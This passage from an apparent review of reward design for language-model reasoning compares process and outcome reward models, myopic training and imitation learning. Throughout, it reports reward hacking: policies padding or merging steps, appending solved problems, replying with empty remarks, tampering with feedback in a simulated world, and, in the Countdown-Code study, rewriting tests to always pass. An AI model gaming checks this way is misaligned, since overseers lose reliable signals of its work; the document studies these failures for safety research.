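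The ORM behaved much like a PRM, though. Across all the steps in the validation set, its predictions agreed with the PRM labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels, which it had trained on, only 77% of the time. This may be partly because outcome labels are hard to predict at early steps. To label the bird's first 300 miles "incorrect", the ORM would have to predict a mistake that the model hadn't made yet. But the ORM also agreed more with the PRM labels at the last step, where the two sets of labels differ only if the answer is right and the reasoning wrong. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is simpler for the ORM than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

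### What reduced each kind of error

The most outcome-based method, final-answer RL, started from a model that had seen only five worked examples in its prompt. The researchers used a form of RL called *expert iteration*: they sampled many solutions, trained the model on those with the right answer, and repeated the process. The most process-based method was imitation of the human-written solutions in GSM8K. At test time, each model produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

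| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| RL against the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then RL against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
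| Imitation, then RL against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, imitation and final-answer RL produced about the same number of right answers, but final-answer RL had a much higher trace error. Final-answer RL needed only one to four label tokens per question, compared with hundreds for imitation. Adding final-answer RL on top of imitation reduced final-answer error to 20.2%. Trace error rose slightly to 12.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

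The "process" side of the comparison between 11.4% and 19.8% is imitation, which involves no grades, so the gap doesn't show the effect of grading steps. Comparing the PRM with the ORM on the same imitation-trained model does show it. The PRM lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5% and final-answer error from 14.8% to 14.1%. The difference in trace error is much smaller than the disagreement between raters.

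A model that imitated human solutions and then trained against the ORM did best on both measures. RL against the ORM without imitation also reduced trace error to 5.5%, using outcome labels and five worked examples. Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error needs either process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it. So on GSM8K, outcome labels could produce mostly sound reasoning, provided that the policy was trained against a learned model of those labels.

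### A myopic method that graded correctness

Unlike RL against the ORM, RL against the PRM selected solutions one step at a time. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, and the one the PRM scored highest was added to the solution. This repeated until the model gave a final answer or had taken 15 steps. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting solutions without filtering for correct answers. Each step was its own episode and earned no reward for what came later, so the training was myopic.

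The remaining difference from MONA is that the PRM judged whether a step was correct, not whether it was useful. Counting a step as a major mistake if the solver would have to undo it added a little foresight, but this penalizes dead ends without rewarding progress.

RL against the ORM, by contrast, passed credit back to earlier steps. The model wrote 96 complete solutions, the ORM chose one, and training reinforced every step of that solution, so an opening step could be reinforced because of a good ending. With a reward model choosing the final solution, the two methods performed almost equally well. When each model instead gave a single answer, always choosing the most probable next word, final-answer error was 34.4% after RL against the PRM and 31.2% after RL against the ORM.

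That gap can't be attributed to myopia, because the two reward models had different labels and very different amounts of data. Preliminary trials gave weak evidence that myopia can reduce accuracy. Choosing solutions one step at a time at test time raised final-answer error by about 1% with the PRM and 3% with the ORM, compared with ranking whole solutions. Often all the candidates for a step contained the same mistake, whereas complete solutions varied more.

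The GSM8K results don't show that myopia prevents multi-step reward hacking. The math problems give a model little opportunity to set up a later reward by doing something undesirable earlier, and the study didn't measure whether any model tried.

### Feedback that an action can corrupt

The same paper argues that process feedback is safer because an agent rated on individual actions gets no credit for making users easier to please later. This argument concerns tasks in which an agent can influence the people who rate it. The paper lists it among the reasons for process feedback that nobody had yet tested empirically. The alternative is to look for tampering and penalize it, which works only when people can detect the tampering. Uesato and colleagues ask how anyone would determine whether a system had influenced its users' preferences.

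The argument applies to later feedback, but an action can also corrupt its own feedback if it takes effect before the rating arrives. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues had already proposed a way to deal with this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). A person could score every proposed action before the agent carries it out, but this is impractical. *Decoupled approval* has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

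Suppose, using invented numbers, that working deserves an approval of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, working scores 1 and pressing scores 10, so even a fully myopic agent learns to press. Now suppose the agent chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and presses the button 20% of the time. Questions about either action then get an average bonus of 2, so working averages 3 and pressing averages 2. Working still scores 1 more than pressing because the bonus no longer depends on which action the overseer is judging.

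The general proof takes one line. Let δ(*s*, *k*) be the overseer's true approval of the queried action *k* in state *s*, and let *c* be the amount that the action actually taken adds to the score. Training changes the policy π in the direction ∇log π(*k*|*s*), which makes *k* more probable, in proportion to the observed score. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the average change is

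> E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k*|*s*)]

The last factor is always zero, so the corruption drops out and, on average, the agent learns from the true approval.

This was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored each feedback score, so the agent could raise its score by pushing a block. An ordinary RL agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. A myopic agent trained on approval tampered in 18%, and decoupling reduced this to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose feedback the blocks could not affect. Another ordinary RL agent, penalized whenever a detector flagged tampering, learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, often without setting off the detector.

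The myopic agent without decoupling tampered when it had the opportunity but made no special effort to create opportunities, much as the theory of control incentives would predict. It gathered apples until its route happened to bring it close to a block, threw the block to get a high score, and went back to the apples.

The researchers made training myopic and also replaced the reward with approval, so the fall from 78% to 18% isn't due to myopia alone. They computed the approval from a network trained on the true rewards, and its forecasts are much better than most human overseers could give. The comparison between 18% and 6% is cleaner because only the decoupling changed, but each figure averages just two training runs.

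The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the overseer might judge. Uesato and colleagues (2020) think this is too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own score. The persuasive note in the survey example would be such an action, because it raises the overseer's opinion of step B but not of step A. The proof doesn't apply in that case, though decoupling might still weaken the incentive to tamper, since the bonus counts only when the agent happens to take step B and ask about B at the same time.

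### Why mathematics is an easy case for outcome feedback

Uesato and colleagues expect good process and good outcomes to coincide more in mathematics than in other domains. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so training on answers also discourages wrong steps. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant can raise reported satisfaction by manipulating its users, and an ORM for that assistant might learn to recognise successful manipulation. The finding that outcome labels can replace step grades is therefore the GSM8K result least safe to apply to agents.

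Step grades are also harder to define outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how researchers have extended PRMs to agent tasks, where they estimate whether an action is correct from eventual outcomes because its correctness isn't clear-cut. Developers of mathematical PRMs often do the same to save money. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists human annotators and the outcomes of sampled continuations as the main sources of step labels. A PRM trained on sampled continuations scores steps by observed results, as an ORM does.

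### More grades on harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison using GPT-4 as the base model and MATH, a harder set of problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, nearly fifty times as many solutions as in the GSM8K study. To get more information from each label, they mostly showed graders solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. Graders stopped at the first bad step.

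The graders could mark a step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also made progress towards the solution. The labels thus included a simple judgement of usefulness. However, the researchers got slightly better results when they scored solutions by treating neutral steps as positive, which discards that judgement. The distinction between neutral and positive had mattered more early in the project, when graders built solutions one step at a time. Some of those solutions got stuck in endless neutral steps, as one would expect if correctness were the only guide.

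The graders also knew the right final answer, which may have affected what they noticed. Yeadon and colleagues gave language models the correct final answers when the models checked the physics solutions. The models then caught more errors in solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that they caught more in solutions with right answers. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of faulty solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. If human graders are at all similar, knowing the answer lets the outcome influence their step grades, and they are most likely to miss errors in solutions with right answers, which are the errors that trace error is supposed to count.

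Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to choose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem. They multiplied its probabilities that each step was correct and picked the solution with the highest product. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time, and the PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting at every number of samples. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

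These reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which they changed only the labels. They used the large PRM instead of human graders to label the same solutions by step or by outcome. Step labels again gave clearly better results, even though the test counted only right answers. Outcome labels from the large PRM did better than automatic checks of the final answer, apparently because the PRM rejected solutions that were right for the wrong reasons. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of feedback explains why the GSM8K study found so little difference between step and outcome feedback. In their own data, a small amount of step feedback performed about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and larger amounts of step feedback performed better.

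*Let's Verify Step by Step* concludes that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. The claim of better performance has good support within mathematics, although *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites later findings that process reward models often fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. The claim of greater safety rests on an argument about what the training rewards. The experiments scored the chosen solutions by their final answers and did not measure trace error.

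Lightman and colleagues also kept the generator that wrote the solutions fixed, rather than training it against the PRM, and left RL for later work. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues cite both this study and the GSM8K study when they describe ordinary RL with step-level rewards, the setup that produces multi-step hacking in their experiments. Step-level rewards do come from this line of work, but neither study used step grades in ordinary RL. The GSM8K version was myopic, and Lightman and colleagues used PRM800K to train a model that only ranked finished solutions.

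Ranking puts much less pressure on a reward model than RL does, but it still exposed weaknesses in the ORM. On the easiest MATH problems, the ORM's choices got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score too highly. The PRM's choices did not get worse on the same pool, but the generator had not been trained to get high scores from the PRM.

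## Step grades as a training reward: how models exploit them

When a PRM supplies the reward in RL instead of only ranking finished solutions, training pushes the policy towards whatever the PRM grades highly, including text that it grades too highly. Ordinary RL also has to combine the grades of many steps into a single number for each step, and the formula it uses can create other incentives.

### Padding and merging

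Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems. Rewarding only correct final answers raised its accuracy on the MATH test from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added a process reward model's (PRM's) grade for every step, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and got worse later.

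In one example of this failure, the problem asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained model began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which the PRM graded 0.98, and eventually produced steps of a single word or an emoji, which still received between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42, and since no grade can exceed 1, the model must have written more than 140 steps.

The formula changes which behavior gets rewarded. For example, suppose a solution has four steps, and the PRM scores three of them 1 and the other 0.

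| Version of the solution | Sum of grades | Average grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one of them wrong | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same, with six trivial steps added | 9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Everything merged into one step, which the PRM passes | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The mathematics is equally wrong in all three versions. Summing the step grades rewards padding without limit, while averaging them rewards padding until the wrong step barely affects the score. Merging the steps into one long step gets a perfect average of 1/1 if the PRM misses the mistake inside it. Using the lowest grade as the reward removes the incentive to pad but still rewards merging.

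*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports both padding and merging during training. The PRM was a 14-billion-parameter language model that wrote an assessment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. It learned from about 63,000 assessments by a larger model. The larger model judged each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter math model, first imitated 113,000 solutions with clearly marked steps, then practised on 17,000 problems with 16 attempts at each.

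In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the PRM marked correct, and 60% was the verdict. A faultless solution already earned full marks, so extra steps raised the reward only if the PRM had found a fault, by making the faulty steps a smaller share of the total. The policy learned to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 training updates and took 39 steps on it after 270.

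Another version divided each step's grade by the number of steps, so a correct step was worth 1/4 in a four-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. The policy learned to put the whole solution into one step. The PRM tried to split this step up, but it usually marked the first piece correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

The policy also learned an exploit that doesn't depend on how the grades are combined. After failing at the given problem, it appended an unrelated problem it could solve, and the PRM graded that one. Reward reached the maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the tests fell almost to zero. A reward model that judged only the final answer failed the same way after about 400 updates.

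Rahman and colleagues stopped the appending with a format rule: a solution earned nothing unless it contained exactly one marked answer and no text after it. With this rule, training on the PRM's verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers. They link inflation and merging to the lack of step penalties.

That success is weak evidence for step rewards. The PRM assessed each step to reach its verdict, but the winning reward used only the verdict and gave every part of a solution the same credit. Another variant gave no credit to a step whose grade conflicted with the result for the whole solution. This raised accuracy on three benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%, but without step penalties it produced even more inflation. The PRM found few faults in very long solutions, so there were hardly any conflicts.

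Models can also pad their reasoning outside mathematics. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a model to make decisions under written policies and cite its reasons. The policies are also written as code, so a program can check exactly whether each cited reason mattered. When the researchers instead trained the model on a weaker check that tested whether the cited reasons were sufficient, it learned to cite extra ones.

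### Fluent steps and valid steps

Padding and merging exploit the formula as well as the PRM. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how easily the grades themselves can be manipulated, using two sizes of Skywork's open PRM and one of Qwen's. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score at the last step. Qwen's looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

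Harmless rewording usually changed the scores by less than 0.1. But changes that made the solution invalid did not always lower the scores much. Adding a false assumption lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for Qwen's. Deleting the question and leaving only the solution lowered Qwen's score by just 0.07.

They then had a computer search for short additions that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The mean score from the smaller Skywork model rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The same additions raised its mean score for flawed solutions to other problems from 0.305 to 0.924, although the reasoning was no better. On those other problems, the larger Skywork model's scores rose by at most 0.07, and Qwen's hardly rose. Each test used only eight solutions, so the results show that such inflation is possible but are weaker evidence of how common it is.

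Ordinary RL exposed weaknesses without any such search. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only a sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

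To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The mean PRM score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording reduced it to 0.472. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% came from something that survived rewording, but not necessarily from better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

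Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That seems too strong for Qwen's PRM, which heavily penalized altered numbers and false assumptions. The RL test was also severe, because the policy was so small that it could solve almost none of the problems and could gain little reward except by fooling the PRM. Still, the results show the risk of judging a PRM on ordinary solutions, because rewording barely changed the Skywork PRMs' scores until a policy had trained against one of them.

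### Where the grades come from

Some of these mistakes have to do with how PRMs get their labels. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's correctness from labels for its *value*, meaning its expected contribution to reaching the right answer. A human grader (as in PRM800K) or another model (as in ScalePRM) can check correctness directly.

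Giving a model judge the right answer can bias its grading, and having the answer may also have biased the graders of PRM800K. Rahman and colleagues found that a judge given the right answer tended to mark flawed steps as correct in solutions that ended correctly, and sound steps as wrong in solutions that didn't. PRMs trained on this judge's labels were slightly worse at finding errors than PRMs trained on majority votes made without the answer.

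Value labels usually come from roll-outs. The best-known example is Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues developed to avoid paying human graders. Gao and colleagues used a version of it in the experiment that led to the 146-point solution. For each step, a language model wrote eight continuations, and the step counted as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer.

Nobody checks the step itself under this rule. If the model can recover from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the wrong step has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, chance of being labeled "correct", because only one of eight continuations has to succeed. An empty step such as "Understand pattern" also passes on any problem that the model can usually solve, because it does nothing to prevent a right answer. Such labels could teach a PRM to give high grades to padding.

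In 2024, Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding each step for progress instead, measured by how much it changes the probability of eventually getting the right answer. A step that contributes nothing then earns about zero, which removes much of the reason to pad a solution. But the probability is still estimated from observed results.

Roll-out labels are therefore outcome feedback in the form of step grades. In mathematics, this mainly adds noise. But if the outcome can be hacked, the labels reward steps that set up the hack, such as the biased sample in the customer survey example. The loan experiment, discussed later, tests approval based on roll-outs.

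### Capping, differencing and taking the minimum

Gao and colleagues tried two changes to stop padding. One, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold from every grade and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a grade of 0.9 becomes 0 and a grade of 0.2 becomes −0.3. Adding good steps therefore doesn't raise the total reward, and adding poor ones lowers it.

*Delta* subtracts the next step's grade from each step's grade. The last step gets no grade, because the reward for a right answer covers it, and the step before it keeps its full grade. If the first three steps of a four-step solution have grades of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their rewards become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The rewards from the first step onwards add up to 0.9, which is the first step's own grade, and those from the second add up to 0.8. Later grades always cancel, so the total credit for any step *k* before the last is

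> α*r*ₖ + reward for a right final answer

where *r*ₖ is the step's own grade and α is the weight on grades. Delta therefore makes the step grades myopic, even though the algorithm is still ordinary RL. Only the reward for the final answer flows back to earlier steps.

Both changes prevented the collapse. With the two combined, the model scored 31.4% on MATH, compared with 30.6% when trained on checked answers alone. Across the six models tested, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points, so the repaired PRM added little to a reward based on checked answers.

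Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself. They trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, so noisy roll-out labels don't explain what they saw. In one of their examples, three steps of planning precede six steps of solution. The table below shows the grades, together with the credit that each step gets from summing and from a strict version of their alternative. (The grades follow from the sums they report, and the credits leave out the usual subtraction of a baseline.)

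| Step | PRM grade | Sum of this and later grades | Minimum-form credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
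| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summing the grades makes the planning steps more probable and every solution step less probable, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM graded well. A policy trained this way learns to plan without ever solving anything. *Minimum-form credit* gives the worst step's grade to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps no credit. The flawed solution then becomes less probable as a whole, as it would after a wrong answer in outcome training. In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a softened minimum, which puts most of the weight on the lowest grades.

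The difference was large for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the three base models tested. With summed grades, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum grade, training stayed stable for over 200 updates, and the best saved version did about as well as a model trained on checked answers.

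By update 270, however, the PRM's reward was rising while the number of right answers fell sharply. The policy had started to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This PRM's input doesn't show whether anything follows a step, so it gives a polite remark a high grade as a harmless beginning. This happened in every run that used only PRM grades. Qwen's PRM failed in much the same way in the study by Tiwari and colleagues, although the reward there was also the lowest step grade.

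Cheng and colleagues avoided the late collapse in their main run by adding checked answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems. This also raised average accuracy to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for checked answers on every problem. Most of that gain came from one of the five benchmarks, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, though the mixture also had the best average with the other two base models. But when they doubled the weight on the PRM's grades in another run with the mixture, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in right answers, and training collapsed within five updates.

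*VeriGate* (2026) uses checked answers differently, to decide when the PRM's grades count. A common form of RL for language models compares several solutions to the same problem, and the model learns nothing if the checker gives them all the same mark. *VeriGate* uses the PRM's grades only in those cases. The paper also reports training a policy on the PRM's score for whole solutions, which rose quickly while correctness hardly changed. When the PRM was used only in those cases, this divergence was much smaller. The PRM can still be wrong when it is used, but a policy gains nothing from fooling it on problems where the checker marks some solutions right and others wrong.

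### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs, and what others use

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1, its open reasoning model of January 2025, but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons. It's hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs extra machinery to retrain it.

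"Inevitably" fits the runs that Cheng and colleagues trained on PRM grades alone, but it is less clearly right for the verdict-based training in ScalePRM, which worked once the format rule was in place. DeepSeek was also cautious about learned reward models in general. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, DeepSeek trained reasoning with rules that check the answer and format, and added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last stage. Even in that stage, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model exploited the helpfulness reward, and that this could reduce performance on complex reasoning tasks.

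Companies publish few details about how they reward their newest models, so most evidence about current practice comes from open research. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* credits the recent progress of reasoning models to RL in which a program checks each answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs are often better than ORMs for choosing among solutions or guiding a search, if reliable step grades are available. They find the advantage much less clear in RL, where rewards for whole solutions can do better.

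For tasks that no program can check, one alternative is to have a model grade the whole answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong grader on medical questions. Under the weak grader, performance on a separate health benchmark peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. Under the strong grader, performance was still improving when training ended. This study didn't grade steps, but models would probably also take longer to exploit step grades if the grader were better.

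### Which exploits a myopic update would remove

Myopic training makes a difference only if the process reward model (PRM) grades steps separately and training would otherwise add up their grades. If the PRM gives one score to a finished solution, the whole solution counts as a single step, and there is no later reward for a myopic update to ignore.

| Exploit | Why it pays | Effect of training each step only on its own grade |
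|---|---|---|
| Appending a solved problem | The PRM grades the wrong problem | None |
| Replying with an empty remark | The PRM finds no error in it | None |
| Merging all steps into one | The PRM overlooks errors in a long step | None |
| Padding to raise an average | One score covers the whole solution | None, unless separate grades replace the average |
| Padding to raise a sum | Later grades count towards earlier steps | Removes the credit for later padding |
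| Planning without solving | Planning steps get credit for one another's grades | Removes that credit, but planning may still be safer than solving |

The first three exploits fool the grader immediately, so they are single-step reward hacks. Padding a solution to raise the sum of its step grades is learned only if training credits a step for the grades of later steps. In the 146-point solution, one late step was just the word "nothing" and was graded 0.13. Ordinary RL could reinforce that step because it led to more steps with positive grades. A myopic update would compare 0.13 with the grades of other steps the model could have written at that point, and almost any sensible step would score higher.

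A model trained myopically can still choose steps because they are unlikely to be marked wrong. Suppose that another planning step always gets a grade of 0.95, while a difficult calculation gets 1 if it's right and 0 if it's wrong, and the model gets it right 70% of the time. A myopic update would favour planning, because the calculation's expected grade is only 0.70, and would do so again at the next step. Ordinary RL with a reward for the right final answer gives the model a reason to finish. A myopic update removes that reason, so it could make this problem worse when steps are graded only for correctness.

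This resembles the endless neutral steps that Lightman and colleagues saw. The myopic training in the GSM8K study could not have shown the full problem because it stopped every solution after 15 steps.

MONA would handle this case differently because its overseer judges usefulness. A third plan for the same calculation is correct but doesn't help, so a competent overseer would give it low approval. This depends on the overseer detecting that the step adds nothing, which several of the PRMs here failed to do.

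## Copying demonstrations: what an imitator inherits

Imitation learning trains a model to copy demonstrations, so the model has no grader to fool. In *behavioural cloning*, the most common form, the model learns to predict each action an expert took from what the expert had seen up to that point. The expert can be a person or a stronger model.

### Why a clone doesn't look for high scores

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the version that developers of language models use. Training looks for the policy π that minimizes

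> Σ log(1/π(*a*|*s*))

where the sum runs over every recorded state *s* and the action *a* that the expert took there. The sum is smallest when the policy makes the records as a whole as probable as possible, so behavioural cloning is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation.

In the customer-survey example, suppose the analyst made the choice 100 times, surveying a random sample (step A) 95 times and recently renewed customers (step B) 5 times. A policy that picks A with probability *p* has a log-likelihood of 95 log *p* + 5 log(1 − *p*). The slope is 95/*p* − 5/(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0.95, so imitation training settles at the analyst's own frequency. Under RL, the expected reward is *p* times the reward for A plus (1 − *p*) times the reward for B. This is a straight line in *p*, so the best policy always picks whichever step scores higher, however small the difference.

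RL reinforces actions the agent tried itself, so a hack no human thought of becomes more likely once the agent happens to try it and scores well. In behavioral cloning, both the actions and the states come from recorded demonstrations, so the model's actions during training don't affect its later training data, and it isn't rewarded for single-step or multi-step hacks. The model may still hack because the expert did, or because it has reached a situation the demonstrations don't cover.

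### Cheating in the records

Demonstrations recorded from stronger models often contain some cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a small amount of it is included in training. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives the puzzle in one file and a test that checks the solution in another, and it can rewrite both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the puzzle or by editing the test so that it always returns "True". A separate check, never used in training, shows whether the model solved the original puzzle.

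The demonstrator was OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which passed by cheating. They then fine-tuned smaller open models on these attempts and trained them further with RL, with passing the test as the main reward.

Right after fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated, about as expected from copying an expert that cheats 1.2% of the time. In RL, though, most of the larger models began cheating far more often within 100 updates, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. Without the demonstrations, only two of the eight models Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to cheat in RL, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

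The demonstrations didn't have this effect on every model. Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after copying the same records, and some smaller models' cheating rates stayed below 20%. In another experiment, the researchers used 2,000 demonstrations each time and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. The three small models tested began cheating later with 5% than with the higher shares, which suggests that the cheats themselves mattered, not just the fine-tuning.

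The models may also have inherited a method of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which copied o4-mini, nearly always cheated by disabling the test, as o4-mini had in some of its attempts. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through RL alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach. But the two models also differ in size, so the demonstrations may not explain the whole difference in method.

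In his interview with Lindner, Filan distinguished between bad behaviour that training rewards and bad behaviour that a model has from the start. Lindner agreed that MONA is mostly about the first kind. A fault copied from demonstrations is already present when RL begins, and RL can reinforce it if it earns reward. Good demonstrations can also reduce reward hacking. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports less of it in RL when the model had first copied a diverse set of demonstrations, probably because it could then do the tasks and relied less on shortcuts.

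### How small mistakes compound

A clone also makes mistakes that the expert never made. Suppose it learns to drive from recordings of a good driver and drifts slightly towards the edge of the road. The good driver never drifted there, so the recordings don't show how to steer back, and the clone becomes more likely to make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average probability that the clone chooses differently from the expert in situations the expert would encounter. Then the clone's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

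> εT²

The limit grows with the square of *T* because the clone has *T* chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can add cost at up to *T* steps. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the limit is 10, out of a maximum total cost of 100. If the expert's cost is zero and the clone can never recover from its first mistake, the expected extra cost is about 4.9, so the limit is only about twice the expected value in this case.

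Ross and colleagues' remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. The first clone learns from the expert's records as usual. The clone then does the task itself, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. Developers add these answers to the records, train a new clone on everything, and repeat. The records soon include the edge of the road and how to get away from it. For DAgger, the extra cost is at most

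> *u*εT + a constant

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the first term is 0.1 in the example, compared with 10 for plain cloning. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the first term is 10 again. The comparison also flatters DAgger a little, because its ε measures mistakes in the situations the clone itself gets into, where imitating the expert may be harder.

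DAgger doesn't bring back an incentive to hack. The expert supplies actions, not scores, so the clone isn't rewarded for reaching one situation rather than another.

Foster and colleagues think the contrast between the two methods is smaller than these formulas suggest. The older analysis holds ε fixed, so doubling the task's length to 200 steps raises the limit for plain cloning from 10 to 40. They instead use the probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once in an episode. Until the first departure, the clone and the expert are in the same situation, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. The clone's extra loss relative to the expert is zero in an episode without a departure and at most *T* in an episode with one.

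In the example, the probability of a departure is at most 100 × 0.001, or 10%, so the extra cost is again at most 10. But Foster and colleagues prove that, with the logarithmic formula above, the limit on this probability depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length. With the same number of demonstrations of a 200-step task, that limit could stay at 10%, and the extra cost would then be at most 20 instead of 40. The limit on the extra cost then grows in proportion to *T*, as it does for DAgger when *u* is small. They also prove that no interactive method can do better in general under the same conditions.

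Those conditions are fairly strict. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, and the model must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly and use the same parameters at every step. Language models meet the last condition, but human experts rarely meet the first. When the expert varies, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues show that interaction doesn't generally help in that case either, though they accept that interactive methods probably have practical benefits that their theory leaves out.

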